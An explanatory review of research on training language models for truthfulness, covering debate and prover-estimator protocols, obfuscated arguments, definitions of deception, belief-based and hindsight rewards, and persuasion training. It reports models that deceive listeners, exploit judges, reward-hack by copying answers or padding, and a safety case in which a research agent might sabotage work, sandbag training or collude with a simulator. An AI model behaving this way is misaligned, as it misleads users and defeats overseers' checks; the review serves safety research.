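Language models were not good enough to debate in 2018, but they were by 2024. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested them as debaters on questions about science-fiction stories that they could read but the judge could not. A tool marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story. After three rounds, the judge chose between two answers.

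| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers made the speakers more persuasive without further training. Each speaker wrote several versions of an argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Debaters that won more often led the judge to more accurate verdicts, whereas consultants that won more often led it to less accurate ones. The researchers suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers, so selection mainly improved a consultant's defence of wrong ones.

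Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the speakers on questions from the same collection. An eight-billion-parameter model debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued to the end from each one. The judge's final confidence in the speaker's answer determined each speech's reward. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, initially agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time, so the experimenters trained it on human verdicts and froze it before training the debaters.

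During training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The consultant also became more convincing, winning about 50% of verdicts, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy with the consultant showed no trend.

After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before. The consultant appeared to quote less, and almost all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. The experimenters also had GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, judge the speeches. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the consultants had learned to exploit one particular judge, as the pessimistic view predicts, while the debaters had learned arguments that worked more widely.

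The experiment gives less support to the idea that debate works because of refutation. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant and 77% of the time with a debate. When two consultants argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and the judge read both side by side, it was right 75% of the time. So seven of the nine percentage points came from reading both sides, without any refutation. Verdicts were also as accurate after one-round debates, which gave the speakers no chance to reply, as after two-round debates.

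### Why the hidden text matters

A judge that hasn't read a story can do little better than guess, so almost any accurate information will help it. A more demanding test gives the judge and the speakers the same information, so that they differ only in ability. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran both kinds of test on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. They prompted existing models to debate without training them.

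Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultants defended the wrong answer half the time. The comparison with a judge answering alone was mixed. On text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 was more accurate after a debate than alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. The weakest judge and a judge as capable as the debaters both did worse with a debate. On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, debate helped all but the weakest judge, but every judge did even better when it could read the article. More persuasive debaters improved accuracy on these hidden-article tasks, though less than in the earlier study, and made little difference on other tasks.

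Kenton and colleagues also tested speakers that defended the answer they would have chosen. Judges tended to accept a lone consultant's choice whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they rejected wrong choices far more often, but also rejected some right ones. On the hidden-article tasks, where the speaker's choice was right 88% of the time, the loss from rejecting right choices outweighed the gain from rejecting wrong ones, so judges were more accurate overall with the lone consultant. However, the opponent widened the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, which is what matters for training.

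The hidden text also helps debate because speakers cannot invent verified quotations from it, although they can invent arguments for either answer. Without verified quotations, a speaker could make up a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that accuracy fell when speakers could only argue and was highest when they could only quote, so the freedom to argue helped speakers defending the wrong answer.

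A mathematics problem provides no such evidence unless a program checks the steps. Without one, the judge has to assess the reasoning itself, which it lacks the ability to do. The 2026 training experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues examines this harder case.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting example, the opponent always knew which half of the range to dispute. A real opponent may know that an answer is wrong without knowing where the argument for it fails. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported in 2020 that this had become a serious problem in their experiments, in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They had already designed rules against several kinds of evasion. One lets a speaker question a saved copy of its opponent that doesn't know how the debate has continued, which exposes speakers who change what their words mean.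 But for all the physics questions they were studying, it seemed possible to build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long false argument in which neither side could find the mistake.

For example, a computer can quickly establish that a large number isn't prime without finding its factors, and for some of these numbers no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. Suppose a liar claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that one of these ten statements is false but can only guess which. If it guesses correctly, the liar divides that range into ten more. The opponent's chance of guessing correctly six times in a row is one in a million.

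The best objection left is that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a liar can say the same about a long, true argument. In terms of the small model, d has fallen to about the level of f, so honesty no longer has an advantage. Checking individual steps doesn't help the judge much, because every step of the true argument is correct and so is almost every step of the false one.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognise the trick in the factoring example, but the false physics arguments looked much like honest ones. Two of the honest arguments had reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest speaker. Even that may not be enough, because if an argument has 100 independent steps and each is 99% certain, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%.

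Writing out the whole argument for the judge does not always work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version a human could check may be far too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own computation is short.

### Estimating doubt instead of finding the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a protocol in which one speaker, the prover, argues for an answer, and its opponent, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw in the prover's argument.

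1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover receives a small reward that is larger, on average, the more the estimator agrees with it.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also breaks the question into a few subclaims that together would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
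4. A random draw based on these probabilities marks each subclaim as true or false, and the protocol works out what this implies for the question. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains the difference and the estimator loses it. If the prover named the wrong direction, it loses the difference instead.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two speakers repeat the process for it with higher stakes.
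6. In the last round, a human verdict replaces the random draw.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither speaker can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Because it expects one of the ten to be false, it can also consistently give the prover's answer a low probability from the start. If the next round is the last, the prover might pick a subclaim at random and bet that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten, the human finds the subclaim true and the prover gains 0.1. The other time, the prover loses 0.9. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and betting that 90% is too high also averages zero. Under the earlier rules, the prover would have won whenever the opponent guessed the wrong subclaim, which would happen nine times out of ten.

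An honest prover can still win. If the estimator rejects a true answer, it must either rate the subclaims inconsistently with that rejection or reject at least one of them too. The prover keeps choosing the subclaim with the largest error until the estimator accepts the claim or the human decides. Because the payoffs grow each round, the prover's gain at that point outweighs its earlier losses.

This works only if the estimator cannot reject the conclusion while making only a tiny error on each subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fairly small number. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. To overturn it, ten of the 40 would have to be wrong. If the estimator spreads those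 ten errors evenly, it gives each of the 40 a 1/4 probability of being wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof with 60 essential steps is much less stable. An estimator can assume that exactly one step is wrong, give each step only a 1/60 probability of being that one, and still reject the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 60.

An honest prover may therefore lose even when every step of its argument is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish unstable true arguments from obfuscated false ones. They suggest that provers could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use the protocol for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. The protocol protects the judge from obfuscated arguments, but it gives her no way to accept the long, fragile and true arguments that concerned Barnes and Christiano.

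A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists and bounds how much more computation it needs than the prover. But the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs the estimator using correct answers that nobody would have in practice, so it doesn't show that training would find one. The guarantee applies to average rewards, so individual debates can still favour the wrong side.

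### What a safety case has to assume about people

The last round depends on a human verdict, or on a model's prediction of one. Suppose people systematically accept a certain kind of false subclaim. An honest estimator gives such a subclaim a probability of 0.1, the prover bets that this is too low, the judge accepts the subclaim, and the prover gains 0.9. The estimator can avoid such losses only by predicting the judge's mistake instead of the truth.

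Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what developers would have to establish before relying on debate training. The sketch comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The argument requires that training has brought the agent close to the best possible play, that the best play is mostly honest, that further training during use keeps the agent honest, and that the setting can tolerate a few errors.

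Several parts of this argument have no evidence yet. The agent might avoid trying certain winning arguments during training so that training cannot reinforce them, and nobody has a reliable way to rule this out. Buhl and colleagues also don't know how to show that the relevant arguments are stable.

Buhl and colleagues make two assumptions about systematic, rather than random, errors in human input. The first is that human judgements depart from the truth only to a limited extent, and the second is that the model simulating the judges departs from real people only to a limited extent. Developers could test the first assumption with trial debates on questions that have known answers, but the results might not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. It is unclear how small the errors would have to be. The second assumption fails if the simulator deliberately misrepresents people,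 perhaps in collusion with the agent. The simulator doesn't need superhuman abilities, so Buhl and colleagues hope tests could show that it is incapable of such a scheme.

They limit the case to research questions that involve no value judgements, where they expect people to be less biased, though still prone to faulty reasoning. Even so, they expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts. They suggest giving judges better tools and letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge, but people may have biases that nobody has identified yet.

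## The view that reward should depend on whether the listener ends up right

Debaters are still rewarded for persuading a judge, so they can benefit from the judge's errors. Supporters of the third view would instead reward a speaker according to how accurate the listener's beliefs end up. In principle, this would protect even a credulous listener, because the simplest way to give it true beliefs is to tell it the truth.

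### What counts as deceiving a listener

In *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024) argue that checking whether a speaker's statements are true isn't enough to test its honesty. In their main example, Sam is selling a house and Luca is deciding whether to visit it. Sam cannot describe every feature, so some omissions are unavoidable. True statements can also mislead. In an example that Abdulhai and colleagues added in 2025, a buyer is truthfully told that a house has many bathrooms and wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms. In another example added that year, a false statement informs the buyer. The seller calls a small house big, and the buyer correctly guesses that it has many bedrooms.

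The 2024 paper therefore defines deception by its effect on the listener. It compares how well Luca does after talking to Sam with how well Luca would have done by acting on Luca's earlier beliefs. If the conversation left Luca worse off, Sam was deceptive, and the size of the loss, called regret, measures how deceptive Sam was. "Doing well" can mean making a good decision or holding accurate beliefs.

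*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) starts from a philosophical definition that includes the speaker's state of mind. Sam deceives Luca if Sam intends to bring about Luca's decision, Luca believes something false, and Sam doesn't believe it. To apply this to AI systems, the paper defines belief and intention through behaviour. Luca believes that the house has a backyard if Luca acts as though this were known to be true, and would have acted differently on learning that it was false. Sam intends to bring about the visit if Sam chose the words for that reason, and so would have chosen differently had the visit already been certain.

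The definitions differ on honest mistakes. If Sam sincerely but wrongly says the street is quiet, and Luca wastes an afternoon, this is deception under the regret definition but not under Ward and colleagues' definition. They also differ on lies that confirm what a listener already thinks. Suppose Luca assumes there is a backyard and plans to visit, and Sam, who knows there isn't one, says there is. Luca's beliefs and plans stay the same, so regret is zero. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, Sam has deceived Luca, because an honest answer would have kept Luca away.

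This second disagreement matters less for training than it seems to, because an honest answer about the backyard would have made Luca's beliefs more accurate and so earned more reward than the lie. The first does affect training, because a penalty based on effects also discourages careless errors, which developers may welcome. Effects are also easier to measure than intentions, which behaviour may not reveal, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge.

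People's judgements of deception seem to depend more on beliefs than on outcomes. In the 2024 study by Abdulhai and colleagues, 50 people rated how deceptive speakers were in short scenarios. For house sales, the ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the damage to the listener's beliefs, 0.34 with the damage to the listener's decision, and 0.70 with a combination of both. The correlation with the combination was only 0.37 for conversations with a nutritionist and 0.48 for small talk between colleagues, so the two measures leave much of what people find deceptive unexplained.

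### Scoring beliefs against the facts

The belief-misalignment measure that Abdulhai and colleagues proposed in 2025 applies this idea to whole conversations about several facts. Their modeled listener is credulous and assumes that each statement the speaker makes about a fact is correct with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. Suppose ε is 0.05 and a buyer thinks there is a 0.4 probability that the house has a garage. If the seller says that it has one, the probability rises to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.03), or about 0.93. In the experiments, a language model reads the conversation and estimates the listener's beliefs in place of this calculation.

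Let φᵢ be 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false, and let bᵢ be the listener's belief in it. The listener's distance from the truth is D = Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ|, and after n messages from the speaker

belief misalignment = (D after the conversation − D before it) / n

If a buyer starts out wrong about one of five features and is wrong about three after four messages, the score is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5. A negative score means the listener's beliefs became more accurate.

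The formula weights all facts equally. A seller who corrects a buyer's mistakes about the garage and the basement, then lies about the noisy street, still gets a negative score, even if the buyer cares only about noise. The formula also divides by n, so a speaker could reduce its penalty by talking for longer. If the seller in the example spread the same harm over eight messages, the score would fall to 0.25.

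Abdulhai and colleagues applied the measure to conversations between language models in four tasks. A seller tries to get a buyer to visit a house, a nutritionist advises a reluctant patient about energy levels, and a charity worker asks for a donation of up to $2. In the fourth task, two negotiators divide books, hats and balls without knowing how much the other values each item. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with an earlier measure of how much the listener's beliefs moved, and 0.61 with a count of false statements. Sixty conversations are too few to establish that belief misalignment is better than the earlier measure, but both did clearly better than counting false statements.

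A count of deceptive statements can be zero even when the listener ends up with false beliefs, as it is for one sales conversation about a laptop. Asked whether the laptop has a touchscreen, the sales agent praises its "responsive panel" and "fluid workflow". By the end, the customer believes that the laptop has all five desired features, although it lacks three of them.

Ordinary training to follow instructions had mixed effects on the measure, which the paper rescales to run from 0 to 1. The trained version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.67 as a house seller, compared with 0.20 for the untrained version. As a nutritionist, the trained version scored 0.33 and the untrained one 0.52. Telling models to be honest didn't reliably help either. With that instruction, the trained Llama seller's score rose slightly, while that of Google's Gemma model fell.

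Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a smaller Llama model as a house seller, using belief misalignment over the whole conversation as a penalty.

| Seller | Task score | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-following version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Model trained to imitate filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning with the penalty | 0.40 | 0.11 |

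The paper's headline figure is a 77.6% reduction in deception, from 0.49 to 0.11, in the housing task only. That compares the new seller with the standard instruction-following model. Compared with the base model, the reduction is 74%. The paper describes the loss in task performance as insignificant, but the task score fell by about a quarter. Some loss may be unavoidable, since the houses never fully matched what the buyers wanted and an honest seller would attract fewer visits. Imitating filtered conversations achieved almost two thirds of the reduction with hardly any drop in the task score.

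The percentage also depends on the rescaling. The raw measure can be negative, so a rescaled score of zero doesn't mean "no deception". If the rescaling is linear over the whole possible range, a score of 0.5 means the conversation left the buyer's accuracy unchanged. The standard model would then have had almost no net effect on buyers' accuracy, and the trained seller would have improved it considerably. That would still be a good result, but not the same as eliminating three quarters of all deception. Training and testing also used the same kind of model to estimate buyers' beliefs, so the result doesn't show whether human buyers would be better informed.

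### Beliefs, decisions and later consequences

Listeners usually want information to help them make a decision, so a developer might prefer to reward good decisions. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) compared these targets in a simulated game. A listener chooses one of three objects, each worth the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Green is worth 2, blue is worth −2 and a circle is worth 1. The speaker knows all the values and can send one message, true or false, such as "green is worth 2". The listener believes it.

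The first speaker's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the true values, so lying never increases it. The second speaker is rewarded when the listener picks the best object on offer. The third speaker's reward is the value of the object the listener picks. None of them is rewarded for harming the listener. Each speaker chooses messages with higher rewards more often, but doesn't always choose the best one. The table shows averages over all 84 possible sets of three objects.

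| Speaker's target | True messages | Value of the listener's choice now | Value if the listener faced other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Picking the best object | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Value of the choice | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The speakers with an interest in the immediate decision exaggerated. If the best object on offer was a circle, one of them might say that circles are worth 2, making the listener more likely to choose it. A listener who keeps believing this may later choose a circle over a more valuable green object.

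When these speakers had to find one message to suit a choice among all nine objects, they told the truth more often, 44% and 53% of the time. The listener's choices among other sets of objects then averaged 0.75 and 0.95, well above the 0.54 achieved by the first speaker, which was always truthful but picked facts at random, many of them irrelevant. When Sumers and colleagues made the speakers choose perfectly, the one that maximised value across all nine objects always sent a true message, and the average rose to 1.28. Perfect speakers that considered only the immediate choice still lied about half the time, but their lies did less damage than in the first test. Listeners averaged about 0.7 in other choices, which is better than with random truths. So a reward for accurate beliefs prevents lies but also needs some measure of relevance. A reward for decisions favours honesty more strongly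 as it covers more of the decisions a listener will face.

A user's rating at the end of a conversation has the same weakness as a reward for one immediate decision, because the user hasn't yet seen the consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) postpone the rating until a simulated user has seen a simulated outcome. They tested this method, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and courses.

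In the shopping task, the chatbot can see the prices and features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. A larger language model plays a customer with a particular requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. It goes through two conversations, decides what to buy, if anything, and says which conversation it preferred. It states this preference immediately in ordinary training, but in hindsight training it first learns how the purchase turned out. To measure how useful the advice was, the experimenters gave a score of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, they divided the lowest price of any suitable option by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

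With immediate ratings, the simulated customers became more satisfied during training while the usefulness of the advice fell below zero. A chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one chatbot or the other.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
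|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the advice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

Participants couldn't tell the chatbots apart until they found out what they had bought. The study was quite artificial, since the experimenters assigned the requirements and participants chose from fixed questions with prepared answers. But it shows that the false claims a chatbot learned to make in training with a simulated customer also misled real people.

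The method works because a chatbot can raise a customer's expectations but cannot change a product's features. For the same reason, the model that simulates the outcome must not see the chatbot's claims. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot then has no incentive to distort the simulation, even if the simulation contains mistakes. But it could still learn to steer customers towards products that the simulator overrates. Some bad advice may also go unnoticed in hindsight. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing further, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase would have had no reason to complain.

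### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Rewarding a speaker for the listener's accuracy can also favour a bad argument for a true claim, like the invented statistic in the supplement example. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) shows how a speaker can learn something similar, and how to prevent it.

Their speaker is a teacher model with seven billion parameters. It receives a mathematics or programming problem and its solution, and writes an explanation. A frozen student model then reads the problem and the explanation, and the teacher's reward rises with the probability the student assigns to the correct solution. The experimenters subtract from the reward a penalty for steps that are probable for the teacher, which has the solution, but improbable for a student that has seen only the problem and the earlier steps.

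Cetin and colleagues used the explanations to train new students and tested the students on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The students' average score rose from 39.2 to 49.5. Explanations from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, raised it to only 46.6, even after another model had tidied them up. When Cetin and colleagues removed the penalty for surprising steps, the teacher learned to copy the solution into its explanation. The frozen student could then predict the solution easily, so the reward was high, but the explanations contained no reasoning to learn from. New students trained on them scored 34.1, worse than with no training.

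The full reward depends on the single most surprising step as well as the average. When the experimenters used only averages, the teacher learned another shortcut. It padded its explanations with repetition, because adding easy steps made the hard ones count for less, and the explanations grew to nearly twice the length of DeepSeek-R1's. This makes it more plausible that a speaker would also learn to exploit the division by n in belief misalignment.

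An earlier experiment at OpenAI trained a model to deceive as well as to help, with the aim of making bad arguments less effective. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems for a much smaller model, the verifier. They instructed the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones that did. After each round, the experimenters trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, using the known answers. If an argument works equally well for right and wrong answers, the verifier can learn to discount it, and the helpful prover then has to find arguments that the sneaky one cannot easily copy.

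Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and the helpful prover solved more problems. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution could judge the helpful prover's final solutions about as well as those it wrote before training. A model trained only to give correct answers solved even more problems, but its solutions became so strange that people checked them more slowly and less accurately. Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the performance lost by training a model to write solutions that others can check.

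They also tried rewarding a prover only for convincing the verifier. Until about the fourth round of verifier training, such a prover could learn to score highly against verifiers trained with a thousandth as much computing power, while solving fewer than 20% of the problems. The helpful prover, whose reward also required correct answers, became more accurate, which supports the view that the target of the reward matters. But the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different instructions, so the training also makes the model better at deception. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people found the sneaky solutions harder to detect as training went on.

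The relative size of the two models mattered too. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller still, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues included a critic trained to convince a judge of the true verdict. This training also requires known answers.

### Who decides what is true

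All these experiments relied on facts the experimenters already knew, such as the features of a house or the solution to a problem. A sceptic could say that developers who know the right answer don't need a listener, because they can reward the speaker for giving it. The mathematics experiment by Kirchner and colleagues partly answers this objection, since rewarding correct answers alone made the solutions harder to check. An advisor also chooses what to mention and what to leave out, and comparing its answers with an answer key doesn't measure those choices.

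A more ambitious reply is that a speaker could learn honesty on questions with known answers and remain honest on others. Some evidence supports this. Liang and colleagues trained chatbots only on shopping, then gave them general tests of whether they make things up. The average score was 0.44 before training, 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. The improvement is modest, and the testers knew the answers to these questions too, so the result doesn't rule out a speaker that is honest where it expects someone to check and dishonest elsewhere.

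Developers who do not know the correct answers could let a trusted model decide what is true, but the speaker would then earn reward for spreading that model's errors. If the trusted model were the judge that Hofstätter and colleagues trained to be wrong about fruit, the speaker would learn to give its listeners false beliefs about fruit. Unlike an ordinary AI judge, however, the trusted model can reach its conclusion without reading the speaker's messages, so the speaker can exploit its existing errors but cannot persuade it to make new ones.

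Even if the reward is computed with perfect knowledge of the facts, it depends on how the modeled listener reacts. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%, and a cautious listener who starts at 40% moves only halfway towards any forecast it hears. To bring this listener to 70%, the speaker has to say that rain is certain. Training the speaker on the listener's accuracy would reward this exaggeration. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, speakers likewise learned to exaggerate to wary listeners whose goals they shared. A person who took the forecast of certain rain at face value would end up 30 percentage points too confident.

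## Does training for persuasion produce falsehoods or better arguments?

On the pessimistic view, a speaker rewarded only for persuasion will learn to exploit its listener's errors. Four research teams have trained or selected language models for persuasion in ways that bear on this prediction, and all four made their models more persuasive. Only two checked whether the messages were accurate, and in most of their comparisons the more persuasive models made more false or unsupported claims. Many of the increases were small, and the checks were imperfect.

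### A reward for every change in belief

Liu and colleagues trained their speaker with a reward that directly measures persuasion. The reward for turn t is (B_t − B_{t−1})/2, where the belief score B_t averages the frozen listener's answers to the three questions about whether it feels understood, persuaded and more open. The score runs from −1 (certainly no) to +1 (certainly yes).

The table shows one test conversation, in which a laboratory manager wants a senior scientist to have a result repeated before publishing it. The scientist's hidden profile includes a dislike of being pressured, even when the argument is good. The belief score starts at −1.00.

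| Turn | What the speaker does | Belief score afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what lies behind the concern | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Presents the extra step as a gain in credibility | −0.98 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Offers a 30-day plan with no forms or committees | +0.45 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Lets the scientist set the terms | +0.94 | 0.24 |
| 5 | Calls it a shared choice, and the scientist accepts | +1.00 | 0.03 |

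Each turn starts from the score at which the previous turn ended, so the intermediate scores cancel out and the rewards add up to 1.00, half the distance from −1 to +1. A speaker therefore can't get more reward by prolonging the conversation, or by upsetting the listener and then calming it down. But the speaker would get the same 0.72 in turn 3 even if the laboratory had no chance of keeping to the 30-day plan.

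The speaker won full acceptance in 5.0% of 120 test scenarios before training and 52.5% after. The best run without the belief reward, which kept the rewards for the listener's decision and the speaker's strategy, reached 35.8%. The belief reward alone produced many conditional acceptances (37.5%) but few full ones (19.2%). Liu and colleagues trained each version only once, so the exact differences are uncertain.

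The belief reward helps because the training algorithm learns by comparing four conversations about the same scenario. If all four earn the same reward for their outcome, the algorithm can't learn from comparing them. This happened in 21% of the groups when the speaker had no belief reward. In the run with a belief reward, small differences in belief allowed the algorithm to learn from 83% of the groups with identical outcome rewards.

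The belief reward also explains why full acceptance fell to 30.0% when Liu and colleagues doubled its weight. A listener who agrees conditionally has changed its mind almost as much as one who agrees fully. In the successful run, the belief reward averaged 0.48 for full acceptance and 0.46 for conditional acceptance, while the decision reward was 3 for full acceptance and 1 for conditional acceptance.

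They also estimated that spelling out who would do what, and when, raised the chance of full acceptance by 16 percentage points but had the worst effect on the belief reward of any kind of message. Asking open questions had the best effect on the belief reward and no clear effect on acceptance. A speaker could therefore raise its belief reward without obtaining a commitment, by making the listener feel understood. This is a fairly harmless case of reward hacking, but it shows that the speaker responds to what the three questions measure.

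The trained speaker also persuaded listeners it had not trained with. On a subset of 60 scenarios, it won full acceptance from the original Qwen listener in 52% of conversations, from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%. With each listener, it did better than every untrained speaker in the comparison. So it had learned more than how to exploit one model's quirks, but exploiting a weakness common to all three, such as accepting figures they cannot look up, could also produce these results.

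Liu and colleagues report no measure of invented evidence or felt pressure. They mention in an appendix that their simulated environment includes metrics for detecting manipulation, but they give no results. To check for reward hacking, they compare the reward for the listener's decision with another model's rating of the speaker's strategy. In the successful run, the two rose together, which counts against one kind of gaming. But the rating covers whether the speaker asks about concerns, addresses them and changes approach after resistance, and a speaker could do all three while using a fabricated trial result.

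The listener is also instructed to end the conversation if the speaker repeats itself or applies pressure without new substance, which discourages the cruder forms of pressure. But it is instructed to drop a concern once the speaker offers sound reasoning or concrete evidence, and since it cannot look anything up, invented evidence may work as well as real evidence.

The speaker's most reassuring habit is asking about the listener's concerns before arguing. Its instructions tell it to do this, and the strategy rating rewards it for doing so, although Liu and colleagues write that the pattern developed without explicit instruction about the phases of a conversation. Training clearly made the speaker better at using the advice, but this doesn't show that a persuasion reward alone would lead a speaker to ask about concerns first.

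### Raising support for a claim

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* uses a simpler reward. The speaker argues for a claim, such as that children under 16 should be allowed smartphones, taken from a debate website, a discussion forum or earlier research on persuasion. A frozen listener, Llama-3.1-8B, rates its support for the claim from 1 to 7, and the speaker's reward is the rise in that rating. The experimenters trained a three-billion-parameter speaker on about 2,700 examples, using two reinforcement learning algorithms.

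With either algorithm, the average rise over a three-round conversation went from 0.21 points before training to 0.38 afterwards. With a single message, it went only from −0.01 to 0.03. The speaker also improved with two listeners it hadn't trained against, as the three-round rise went from 1.34 to 1.67 with a Mistral model under the better algorithm, and from 0.80 to 0.87 with a Qwen model. The choice of listener mattered far more than the training, since even the untrained speaker moved Mistral much further than the trained speaker moved Llama.

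The trained speaker came close to an untrained Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which scored 0.44 with the original listener. It was still far behind DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model in the comparison, which scored 1.27.

The experimenters argue that strong models disclose information selectively, as Bayesian persuasion predicts, and that reinforcement learning can teach the principles behind this. Their evidence for the first claim is that larger, untrained models' messages became less alike as a conversation went on. For the trained speaker, they cite example conversations where it supplied more information than before. Neither observation shows that a speaker held back an inconvenient fact. A speaker that invented a new statistic in every round would also send varied, information-rich messages.

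The set-up could hardly have shown selective disclosure anyway, because the speaker, unlike the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, has no private evidence to reveal or withhold and is not required to tell the truth.

In one example conversation, the claim is that ice melts when it is warm enough. The untrained speaker gave a short, accurate explanation, and the listener stayed neutral. After training, the speaker wrote a much longer explanation, which wrongly stated that the melting point gradually rises as the ice gets warmer, and the listener began to support the claim. The listener still ended up closer to the truth, so a reward for the accuracy of the listener's belief would also have favoured the longer explanation.

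In another example, the trained speaker cited two studies, with authors and dates, to support its case about smartphones. The experimenters don't report checking these citations or the accuracy of the messages in general. A few examples can't show whether training made errors more common.

The listener's instructions again gave the speaker an advantage. They say that the speaker wants to influence the listener but "still uses the information objectively", and that the listener isn't naive. A listener that follows these instructions may discount the speaker's conclusions but believe its factual claims, which are what a speaker could most easily invent.

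### Competing for shoppers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, checked the messages as well as their effects. They trained two eight-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. They used 1,024 examples of each kind of source for training and another 1,024 for testing, and instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

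For each source, the speaker wrote two competing versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, each with a short biography. Some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each member commented on the two versions and chose which product to buy, candidate to support or post to like. The audience saw only the finished texts, so they could not compare a pitch with the original product description.

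El and Zou trained the speaker on these choices in two ways, both of which reward a message only for its appeal. In rejection fine-tuning, the speaker learns to imitate the version most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote before that version. In text feedback, it also learns to predict the audience's comments, which may reveal what made a version appealing.

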